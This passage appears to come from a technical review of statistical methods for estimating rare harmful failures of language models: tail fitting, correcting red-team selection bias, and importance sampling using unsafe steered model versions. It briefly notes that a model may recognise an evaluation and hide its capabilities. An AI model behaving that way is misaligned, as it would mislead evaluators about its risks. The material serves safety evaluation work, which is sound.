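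However, the counterexample doesn't show how often the failure will occur. The rare mode in Schwarzer and Niekum's password game consisted of prompts ending in 24 optimised tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁰ possible endings, so no ordinary user will type an optimised one by accident. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding an input that causes a failure, the aim of red teaming, from estimating how often the model produces that failure.

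Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and that it can miss real ones, either because it searches the wrong kind of prompt or because it gets stuck before reaching the worst one. For example, an optimiser that alters only the last few tokens of a request will not discover that the model complies when the request is part of a long role-play. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts also depend on assumptions, and suggest that developers weigh these against the assumptions behind optimisation.

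The objection about irrelevant failures is weaker for deliberate attacks than for accidental harm, because an attacker with the same optimiser can find the same prompts, however unlikely they are to arise by chance. The objection about missed failures applies in both settings. A failed search is evidence about that search method and its budget, and an attacker may have a better method.

Optimised prompts therefore belong in a safety assessment, but not in the set used for the fit. Even three of them, added to 1,000 random prompts, could determine the slope of a line fitted to the ten highest scores.

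### Correcting for known selection

If the evaluator knows each prompt's probability of entering the set, reweighting can undo the selection. A prompt with a 10% chance of being kept counts as ten prompts from the generator, and one with a 50% chance counts as two. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Assurances in Software Testing* describes how ecologists use it to correct surveys that concentrate on places where they have already found a species, and recommends developing similar corrections for searches that learn.

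For example, suppose a red team generated 100,000 prompts, sampled one response to each and kept the 500 prompts that produced a failure. The team then sampled each kept prompt repeatedly and found that 20 had a failure rate of about 50%, 50 had a rate of about 10%, and the rest had lower rates. Dividing each count by its failure rate gives about 40 prompts at 50% and 500 at 10% among those generated. The share of generated prompts with failure rates of at least 10% is therefore about 540 in 100,000, or one in 185. Without this reweighting, the evaluator would have estimated the share as 70 in 500, or 14%.

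This correction works well for the upper tail, because dangerous prompts have small, stable weights, but badly for ordinary prompts, whose weights are huge and depend on low failure rates that are hard to measure. The example also assumes the evaluator knows that the team generated 100,000 prompts. If nobody recorded the total, the evaluator has to estimate it from the weights, and a few prompts with very low failure rates will dominate the result. In the lognormal example, 1,000 kept prompts would then provide only about as much information as 34 random ones.

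Someone who trusts the lognormal can instead subtract σ² from the fitted log-mean. With 200 kept prompts, the standard error of this correction is a factor of about 1.4, even if the distribution is exactly lognormal. The correction also assumes that the lognormal shape extends down to ordinary prompts, few of which are in the kept set.

When each kept prompt is the worst of k independent draws, the evaluator can divide the estimated survival function by k. This selection loses little information about the tail. If 1,000 prompts are each the worst of 50, the ten with the highest failure rates will usually be the same, or nearly the same, as the top ten of all 50,000. The correction works only if the evaluator knows k and the team ranked the draws by failure rate rather than by guessing which prompts looked dangerous.

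None of these corrections works when a person keeps the prompts that seem interesting, because nobody knows how likely each prompt was to be kept. It is simpler to save every prompt the generator produces, including failed attacks, and draw the fit set at random from the full record. This works only if the generator stayed the same throughout. If attackers will use a different generator, the evaluator needs random draws from that generator or the closest available imitation.

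### Treating a whole search as one draw

When an attack search learns from its earlier prompts, the prompts are not independent, but complete runs of the search can be. The evaluator runs the same attack program many times, each with a new random start and the same budget, and records the highest failure rate found in each run. These results are independent draws from one distribution, so the evaluator can fit a tail to them in the usual way. For example, after 200 runs of 500 queries each, a Gumbel-tail fit to the ten highest failure rates would forecast the highest failure rate in 2,000 runs.

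When each search counts as one data point, the one-in-2,000 level becomes the failure rate that one search in 2,000 will reach. This forecast suits a threat from many separate attackers with similar tools. It does not apply to a single attacker who searches ten times as long, since a longer search may reach prompts that no short one can. The approach also requires many queries, because 100,000 yield only 200 data points, and measuring the failure rate of the best prompts takes more.

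The runs must not share information, so a program that starts each run from the previous run's best prompt breaks the assumption. Every run should also use its full budget. If a run stops as soon as it finds a prompt with a failure rate above 50%, the evaluator won't learn how much higher a rate the full run would have found.

How a team decides when to stop testing also matters. If it stops after a long period without failures, or continues until a dramatic one occurs, the sample size depends on the results. Some statistical bounds remain valid whenever the team stops, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers one for the chance of encountering a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Choosing when to stop and choosing prompts based on earlier results are separate problems, and solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

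To forecast what a longer search would find, the evaluator has to model how the search improves. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues did this for software in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024). They took short stretches of a fuzzing campaign, in which the fuzzer's behaviour changed little, and shuffled the order of the results within each stretch. Each shuffled stretch then resembled random draws from a fixed distribution, so they could apply standard estimators to it. They plotted the estimated rate of new discoveries against campaign length on logarithmic axes, found a nearly straight line, and extended it.

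The tests covered five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. An existing method from ecology, which assumes independent draws, gave forecasts that were too low for four of the programs. The new method's error was at least ten times smaller for four of the five. The longest forecasts extended a campaign by three times its current length, much less than the factor of 100 or more that evaluators want for language models.

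### Evidence from language models

The size-biased and worst-of-k results follow mathematically from their assumptions, so they hold for language models to the extent that real red teams select prompts in those ways. The size of the errors in practice depends on the spread of the failure rates and on selection rules that teams may not have recorded.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, using only the mildest kind of attack to forecast other attacks more than quadrupled the squared error. The researchers chose this mismatch themselves, so the result shows that a change in the type of attack can make a forecast much less accurate, but it doesn't show how much real attackers change their methods.

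The tests by Feng and colleagues come closest to treating a whole attack as one draw, because each attempt runs the attack program from scratch. But the researchers forecast the share of requests that attackers would break, not the highest failure rate a search would find.

A comparison of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini shows that a forecast for one kind of attacker may not apply to another. The attack that succeeded less often on the first attempt had succeeded on more requests by the fifteenth, so a developer who tested only single attempts would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat over repeated attempts.

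## Checking a fitted tail and reporting it

An evaluator may fit the wrong curve even to a random sample of prompts from the right source. Five checks can reveal this before anyone relies on the forecast. The first and quickest is a plot, and the last and most direct is a trial forecast of results the evaluator already has.

### Plotting log survival against score

The evaluator plots log survival against the elicitation scores, as in the Gumbel-tail method, and checks whether the right-hand end is straight. The forecast will probably be too high if that end bends downwards and too low if it flattens out. One or two points far to the right of the others suggest a rare mode. Points in vertical columns mean that the evaluator took too few samples per prompt. With 100 samples, for example, one, two and three failures give scores of −1.53, −1.36 and −1.25, and no scores in between are possible.

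Real plots are often ambiguous. When Jones and colleagues plotted failure rates from sampled responses, many but not all of the tails were roughly straight.

A numerical version of this check uses the gaps between neighbouring scores. Multiplying the gap between the i-th highest score and the next one by i gives an adjusted gap, which has the same average for every i if the tail is straight. With ten scores, the evaluator can divide the average of the four adjusted gaps for the highest scores by the average of the other five. On a straight tail, this ratio lies between about 0.23 and 3.9 in 95% of samples.

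That range is too wide to detect bends that cause large forecast errors. For the top ten of 1,000 lognormal scores, the ratio is typically only about 1.3, yet extrapolating a straight line gives a one-in-100,000 level of 45 when the true value is 71.

Even a large sample may not be enough to estimate a tail's curvature reliably. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the curvature of the tail of response lengths from more than 600,000 WildChat prompts. The curvature's contribution to the forecast error was −4.7 units when they used a narrow range of the data and +2.5 units with a wide range. The estimated slope was much more stable, changing by at most 30%.

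The evaluator should also read the highest-scoring responses. In one test, Zhou scored responses by how improbable they were under another language model. Some of the highest scores came from program code, website boilerplate and stray formatting, which have little in common with ordinary replies. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any model.

### Refitting at several thresholds

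Next, the evaluator repeats the fit with the top 10, 20, 50 and 100 scores and compares the forecasts. A steady drift suggests a curved tail, while a sudden jump suggests that the forecast depends on a few prompts.

In the earlier score-normal example, curvature makes the forecast drift from about 18% using the top 100 scores to 13.5% using the top ten, towards the true level of 11%. But with ten scores, one standard error either side of the forecast spans roughly 9% to 19%, so random variation could easily hide the drift. Agreement between thresholds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the top ten scores make up half of the top 20.

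Evaluators should choose the main threshold before they see the forecasts, since otherwise they may pick the one that gives the most convenient result. Using a formula to choose it doesn't fully prevent this. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova, 2019) points out that most classical methods for heavy-tailed data depend heavily on settings that the analyst has to choose. It proposes two methods without such settings, one of which measures how far the gaps between the logarithms of the highest values depart from an exponential distribution, much like the gap comparison above.

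### Comparing families and measurement scales

The evaluator then fits other plausible distributions to the same data. The check fails if several fit about equally well but their forecasts fall on both sides of the limit that matters for the decision. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the extreme-value fit separately for each forecast, but leave this to future work.

The scale of measurement matters as much as the distribution family. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, give the example of North Sea waves, where an engineer could analyse either wave height or its square, which is proportional to the drag force on a structure. With the same weekly maxima, the estimated shape parameter ξ was −0.12 for height and 0.11 for its square. The first value implies that waves have a maximum possible height, and the second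 implies that they don't. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.66 metres using height and 16.27 metres using its square.

In theory, squaring the data should not change the shape parameter of a tail whose true shape is zero or negative. But this holds only in the limit, which real samples never reach. Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate the best power transformation together with the other parameters, so that the final interval includes the uncertainty about which power to use.

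Failure rates are even more sensitive to this choice. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, the one-in-100 level is 0.7% and the one-in-1,000 level is 6.6%. The table compares straight tails drawn through both levels on three scales. One in 316 is halfway between one in 100 and one in 1,000 on a log scale.

| Scale on which the tail is straight | One-in-316 level | One-in-100,000 level |
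|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3.7% | 18% |
| Elicitation score | 2.5% | 44% |
| Logit | 2.2% | 87% |

Ten prompts could not distinguish 2.5% from 2.2%, but the last two forecasts differ by a factor of two.

An evaluator who keeps the untransformed failure rates can restrict the fit to tails compatible with their upper limit of 100%. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a paper on evaluating search systems, rules out positive values of ξ because its similarity scores cannot exceed 1. For failure rates far below 100%, this restriction could make the forecast much too low. In the worked example, the forecast could not exceed the 18% in the first row, because a straight tail is the heaviest the restriction permits. Transforming the rates to a scale without an upper limit avoids the restriction, but the evaluator still has to justify the choice of transformation.

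### Resampling the prompts

To estimate the margin of error, the evaluator draws a new set of m prompts from the fit set, with replacement, and repeats the whole forecast. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts give an approximate interval. If the prompts come in families of near-copies, the evaluator should resample whole families. If the failure rates come from sampled responses, the evaluator should resample the responses too.

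The interval around a forecast can be too wide to be useful, and with ten scores it usually is. In the worked example, the forecast is 44%, but the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 91% even if we knew the tail was straight.

It is also a bad result if the forecasts fall into separate clusters. Each prompt is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If the fit set contains one isolated prompt with a 30% failure rate, as in an earlier example, the forecast is around 44% in the resamples without that prompt and above 90% in most of the others.

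### Hiding the top of the data

The most direct check is to forecast scores the evaluator already has. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator can hide the ten highest scores, fit a line to the next 90 and check how well the line predicts the hidden ones. The remaining scores must keep their original ranks, so the eleventh-highest still counts as 11th out of 1,000. Counting it as the highest of 990 would repeat the mistake of the developer who forecasts from the prompts left after a patch.

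The fitted line fails this check if the hidden scores lie mostly on one side of it. The highest score alone is a poor test because it varies so much by chance. In the worked example, even if the true line were known exactly, the highest of 1,000 failure rates would have a 95% chance of lying anywhere between about 2% and 35%. Evaluators who test many behaviours can learn more by checking whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

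Alternatively, the evaluator can fit the tail to 100 randomly chosen prompts, forecast the worst of the other 900, and repeat this with new random splits. This resembles the real task more closely. But the results of 200 splits are not independent, because about 90% of them check the forecast against the same prompt, the worst of all 1,000.

Near-copies also have to stay on the same side of the split. For example, Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 requests into two groups, and the set consisted of 309 original requests with 25 rewordings of each. If an evaluator split such a set at random, almost every original would have rewordings in both groups, and the forecast would look more accurate than it would be for new requests.

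Neither version tests the full extrapolation. To test a ratio of 100 with only 1,000 prompts, the evaluator would have to fit the tail to about ten of them. An evaluator who uses either version to pick the best of several methods needs new data to measure the chosen method's error fairly.

### Errors that the checks miss

Each check can give a reassuring result when the forecast is wrong.

| Check | What it can miss |
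|---|---|
| Plot of log survival | Slight curvature, and any bend beyond the highest observed score |
| Refits at several thresholds | A bend above the highest threshold that leaves enough scores to fit |
| Comparison of families | A true shape that none of the candidates resembles |
| Resampling | Error from the assumed shape, which is the same in every resample |
| Hidden top scores | A change in the tail beyond the hidden scores |

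Schwarzer and Niekum may have found a bend of this kind in WildChat conversations. They used fit sets of 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest toxicity rating among 50,000. The forecasts were too high by 2.5 units on average, and the rank term explains only 0.8 of that. They attribute this to an upper limit on the scores that the deployment sets came close to and the fit sets did not, so the fitted line continued past it. The forecasts were also too high in simulations with a uniform distribution, which has an upper limit too.

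None of the five checks can detect a rare mode that is absent from the fit set, a difference between test and deployment prompts, or a grader that consistently mislabels one kind of response. They can also miss selection on outcome, because prompts kept for causing failures can still fit a lognormal well. To find these errors, the evaluator needs to know how the team collected the prompts and graded the responses.

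### Zhou's protocol for comparing tail shapes

An evaluator who runs many checks and can change the method after each one may get a convincing result that is due only to chance. Zhou tried to prevent this by setting the rules in advance in the toxicity study described earlier, which tested whether models with similar average toxicity can differ in how heavy their tails are.

The four open-weight models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and all completed the same 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset. Two models qualified for comparison only if they met five conditions:

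1. The 95% interval for the difference between their mean ratings lay within ±0.10 on the logit scale.
2. The interval for the difference between the averages of their worst tenths lay within ±0.20.
3. Each model had at least 500 ratings above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test, the Anderson–Darling test, did not reject the fitted distribution for either model.
5. Raising or lowering the threshold by two percentile points changed each model's estimated ξ by less than 0.05.

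The first two conditions require positive evidence that the models are similar. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample. For a pair that met all five conditions, Zhou would report a difference in tail shape only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

These rules caught three false positives. The first came from a 2,000-prompt pilot that compared Qwen2.5-3B to the same model with random noise added to its inputs. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each fit used only 100 ratings above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The 95% intervals in the pilot already overlapped widely, so resampling alone would have cast doubt on the difference.

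The second false positive was that the tails looked heavy on the original 0-to-1 scale. Estimates of ξ were 0.9 to 1.2 on that scale but fell to about zero after the logit transformation. Before the transformation, the fits for three of the four models failed the goodness-of-fit test. Qwen's fit passed, although its estimate of 0.91 was just as misleading. Mistral-Nemo's estimate changed from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold rose from the 95th percentile to the 99th.

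The upper limit of the ratings explains both values. For small probabilities, the logit nearly equals the logarithm. If the logits have an exponential tail, the ratings follow a power law until they approach 1, which produces a large positive ξ. Near 1, the ratings cluster just below the limit, and ξ turns negative. Among Mistral-Nemo's ratings above its 99th percentile, 14% exceeded 0.9. After the transformation, all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test at the 99th percentile. The intervals for ξ lay entirely below zero for two of them, so their tails may be slightly lighter than exponential.

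The third false positive appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met the first four conditions and differed by 0.139, with non-overlapping intervals, but only at the 97th percentile. Qwen's estimate varied too much between nearby thresholds, so the pair failed the fifth condition. An analyst who had looked only at the 97th percentile would have reported a difference.

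Zhou also gives a formula for the number of exceedances needed from each model to detect a difference d in the shape parameter:

N ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/d².

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If ξ is close to zero and d is 0.10, the formula gives the 1,570 exceedances mentioned earlier, or about 31,400 prompts when the threshold is the 95th percentile. Halving d quadruples both numbers. The formula gives only a minimum, because Zhou's rules are stricter than the test it assumes. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, the rules detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but a difference of 0.10 in fewer than half.

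Zhou concluded that tail shape did not distinguish these models, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one dataset, and only one of the six pairs was similar enough to compare. That pair differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou chose the 99th percentile for this final comparison after seeing the results, and 30,000 prompts give only 300 exceedances there, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The protocol has also not yet confirmed a real difference in tail shape between language models, so we know less about its ability to recognise true claims than to reject false ones.

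The protocol was also designed to compare models, not to forecast a maximum. Two models with the same ξ can have very different worst cases, and a forecast at an extrapolation ratio of 100 can be inaccurate even when the estimate of ξ is stable. Evaluators who make such forecasts can still adopt the protocol's main precautions by fixing the sample size, scale and range of thresholds in advance and reporting the results at every threshold.

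### What to report

A reader can't judge an extrapolated percentile without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A report should include:

- **Choice of prompts:** where they came from, and whether anyone kept or removed prompts because of the model's responses.
- **Measurement:** the number of samples per prompt, the temperature and the accuracy of the grader.
- **Fit:** the family, the scale, the threshold and the number of scores above it.
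- **Extrapolation ratio:** the sizes of the fit set and the deployment set.
- **Rival forecasts:** the results under other families that fit about equally well, with a margin of error.
- **Held-out error:** how far trial forecasts were from the actual values, and at what ratio.
- **Population:** the model version and the kind of prompts to which the number applies.

Here is a statement for an invented evaluation, based on the worked example:

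> The evaluation team drew 1,000 prompts at random from one attack generator and kept all of them. It sampled 1,000 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, then 5,000 new responses for each of the 30 prompts with the most failures. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 94 of 100 flagged responses. The highest measured failure rate was 6.6%. A Gumbel-tail fit to the ten highest elicitation scores gives a forecast of 44% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, an extrapolation ratio of 100. If the tail is straight, the 95% interval is 17% to 91%. A score-normal curve through the same one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels gives 34%, and a straight tail on the logit scale gives 87%. In trial forecasts from 100 prompts to the other 900, the median forecast was 1.4 times the actual value, but the team could not test forecasts at a ratio of 100. The forecast applies to this version of the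 model and to unselected prompts from this generator. It does not cover attackers who refine their prompts, and the test could easily have missed any type of prompt rarer than one in 1,000.

All these forecasts would lead to the same decision if the developer's limit for the worst prompt were 10%. With a limit of 50%, the decision would depend on which curve was right, and the team would need to test more prompts.

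## Estimating or bounding rare failures without a fitted tail

When several plausible curves lead to different decisions, the evaluator can look for a method that doesn't need a curve. One option is to test cases where failures are common, then correct for how rare those cases are. Another is to calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be when a sample of a given size contains no failures. These methods have their own demanding requirements, such as access to the model's weights or a very large sample.

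### Importance sampling in numbers

Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 is in cipher, and the model fails on these half the time. Another one in 10,000 is a long role-play, and the model fails on 30% of these. It never fails on other prompts. The average failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 0.3, or 8 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts with one response to each would produce no failures 92% of the time.

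An evaluator who suspects ciphers but has never thought of role-play tests 500 cipher prompts and 500 ordinary ones. Cipher prompts are 5,000 times as common in this test as in deployment, so each cipher failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The model fails on about 250 of the cipher prompts, which adds up to 0.05 failures in 1,000 responses, or 5 in 100,000.

This figure is correct for ciphers but leaves out role-play. The usual 95% interval would run from about 4.6 to 5.4 in 100,000, which excludes the true value of 8, and the evaluator could not tell from the results that anything was wrong.

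The usual safeguard of drawing a tenth of the prompts from the deployment distribution helps little here. Those 100 prompts have a 0.3% chance of including a role-play prompt on which the model fails. That failure would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1,000 in 100,000. If the evaluator repeated the test 1,000 times, about 997 estimates would be close to 5 in 100,000 and three would be close to 1,000 in 100,000. The method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

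### Searching for failures or extrapolating from logits

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a fitted distribution. They tested both on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts, which were strings of random tokens from eight sources, such as English words or Python code.

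For each source, the researchers chose up to 256 tokens that the model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They knew the true probabilities from running about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One made individual tokens more common in the prompts if they tended to raise the target token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability). The other took a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target logit.

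The other two methods extrapolated. The Gaussian method measured how far the target's logit fell below the highest logit on each prompt, fitted a normal distribution to these gaps, and estimated how often the gap would reach zero. The independence method split the model's final internal state into two parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,000 real samples into over four billion artificial ones.

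The table converts the average squared errors on a log scale into typical factors.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Independence method | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The first row represents ordinary sampling, which would produce almost all zeros. Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four or more. Wu and Hilton had already adjusted each method's estimates with a correction learned from other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, so an evaluator without such data would probably do worse.

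The Gaussian method was barely better than a constant guess. It closely resembles a lognormal fitted to all the failure rates, because ordinary prompts determine the curve in both cases. The independence method improved with more samples only up to a point and remained worse than importance sampling, so its remaining error came from the independence assumption. The error in the score-normal model of Jones and colleagues probably also came from that model's assumption. These results are a reason for caution about fitting the whole distribution. They are less relevant to the Gumbel-tail method, because neither the Gaussian method nor the independence method fitted only the highest values.

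Searching for failures also has limits. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero, whereas treating the outputs as random immediately gives a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the researchers did this work, remains more interested in methods that don't need to find a failure first. It hopes developers could use them to train models against failures no search can find.

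Researchers have since pursued both approaches:

- *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any samples. The calculation is more efficient than sampling, but the networks were simple and untrained.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million.
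- *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts computing effort towards promising partial responses while the model is still writing them. It needs the model's internal activations but no second model.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the scores of its sampled responses were far from normally distributed, so a bell curve would understate how likely extreme scores are. The paper links this departure from normality to each token's dependence on earlier ones.

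### Rare responses to a known prompt

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the model's responses instead of the prompts. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to a fixed request, which is the failure rate a tail fit takes as input.

They first showed why this takes so many samples. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's refusals). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

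Grader errors may explain part of the increase, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment. One wrongly flagged response in 7,400 would be enough to produce the 74%.

To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers altered the target model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the unsafe version is 4,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/4,000, so the estimated failure rate is 400/4,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000.

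Real weights vary much more than this because they multiply over every token in the response, so a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. To limit the variation, the researchers mixed the two models' token probabilities and could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, after which the probabilities are identical and the weight stops changing.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison is weak for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 samples, in which a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time. The main comparison also left out requests with no harmful responses in the reference sample, which makes the reference values for rare failures too high on average.

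Some estimates were far too low to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure rate was about five in a trillion, while a rewording of the same request had an estimated rate of 0.15%. The first figure could be accurate, or the unsafe version may have failed in different ways from the original model and missed the original's most likely harmful responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that the procedure for choosing the unsafe version also needs some harmful responses to learn from, so the paper trains its own unsafe version without them.

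The estimates did help to identify dangerous wordings. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated rate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

Importance sampling can also improve a fitted tail. It can estimate the probability of a harmful response in any wording, not just the exact sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used, and it may take little enough compute to run on thousands of prompts. The fit then uses failure rates closer to the ones that matter.

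### Arithmetic problems with known probabilities

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* searches over prompts. Its test set has nine templates for school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers. Every variant is equally likely, so the evaluator knows the exact probability of each prompt.

Failures were concentrated on a few values. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7. The search uses the cross-entropy method. Over ten rounds, it makes the values that appear in failures more common, then uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

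The largest saving by far was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where this method required 156 times fewer test cases than uniform sampling for the same precision. A failure there meant that the majority of 16 answers to the same problem was wrong. With a majority of four, the saving on the same template fell to a factor of 1.06. Across the 17 combinations of model and template tested with the largest number of votes, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6. With the smallest number of votes, it was about 2.

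Voting helps because it removes the model's random errors and leaves its consistent ones, which are easier for the search to target. An evaluator estimating the chance that a single response is harmful may not get this benefit.

All three models fell short of "five nines" (99.999% reliability) on the template used to compare them, with failure rates from about one in 4,000 to one in 1,600. Where a model never failed on a template, the paper gives only an ordinary upper limit on the failure rate, about five in a million. The search cannot improve until it finds a first failure. It also adjusts each blank in the template separately, so it may work poorly for failures that require a particular combination of values.

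Real requests do not come from a template with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the prompt distribution as the output of another language model. The evaluator can then calculate each prompt's probability, but the estimate applies to that model's prompts, not to those of real users.

### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

An evaluator who has a less safe version of a model, such as one with its refusals removed, can also mix the two versions by taking a weighted average of their logits at each token. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to the original model.

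Suppose the failure rate is 30% when the original model has a weight of 0.4, 9.5% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.6. Each increase of 0.1 divides the rate by about 3.2, so extending this trend to a weight of 1 gives a rate of 0.03%. A few hundred responses per mixture are enough to estimate the trend, whereas observing three failures from the original model would take about 10,000 responses.

This method also extrapolates from a fitted line, but over models instead of prompts. With 300 responses at the last mixture, the evaluator could easily measure 4% instead of 3%, which would raise the forecast to about 0.07%. The line may also bend before it reaches the original model, and no theorem rules this out.

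The two versions may also fail in different ways. If the unsafe version answers harmful requests directly while the original gives the same information only in stories, adding more of the unsafe version will mostly produce direct answers. The line would then forecast how often the original answers directly, but not how often it gives harmful information in stories.

### How much a clean result can show

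Kaur asks how far a test without failures should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator is choosing between two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With p at 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench benchmark, this factor is 0.77. Even odds would become 0.77 to 1, so the clean result would hardly matter. The table gives the number of clean tests needed for stronger evidence.

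| Effect on the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result on Kaur's maximum of 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur chose to compare p with a rate half as high, but this doesn't affect the conclusion much, because comparing p with a rate of zero would only halve the required number of prompts.

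Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and a new model fails half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with the smallest suite, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% with the largest, which has 2,100. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. A result with no failures is easier to interpret, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass 299 prompts less than 5% of the time, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. But a model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

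Kaur audited the suites' sample sizes more than the suites themselves. The audit assumed the same failure rates for all of them, and two don't measure harmful responses. One of these tests whether models refuse safe requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions.

The same calculation applies to red teams that adapt their attacks, if each whole campaign counts as one test. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how informative a failed attack would be.

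To judge how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the evaluator has to measure how often such campaigns succeed against a model known to have it. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report this rate. Even this measurement would be misleading if the model being tested recognises the evaluation and hides what it can do.

Kaur's limit applies only to ordinary random tests that find no failures, so it doesn't rule out the other methods. Importance sampling avoids the limit by testing on a different distribution where failures are common. A fitted tail uses the measured failure rates of many prompts, which contain more information than a count of zero failures.

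### Which method suits which decision

| Method | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted tail | Failure rates for a random sample of prompts | The tail has another shape, or a rare mode is missing |
| Importance sampling over prompts | A known probability for each prompt and a search that covers the failures | The search misses a region, so the estimate is too low |
| Importance sampling over responses | The model's weights and an unsafe version that fails in similar ways | The unsafe version rarely gives the original's harmful responses |
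| Extrapolation between models | Both versions and their logits | The line bends, or the two versions fail differently |
| Clean random test | A sample as large as the claim | Deployment prompts differ from test prompts |
| Repeated red-team campaigns | Independent campaigns and reference models | The model behaves differently when tested |

A developer deciding whether a new version is safer on a fixed list of dangerous requests should use importance sampling over responses, because it has the model's weights and knows the prompts. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the responses can't use that method as Angell and colleagues designed it. The auditor can sample responses, report an upper limit, and fit a tail if enough prompts have measurable failure rates.

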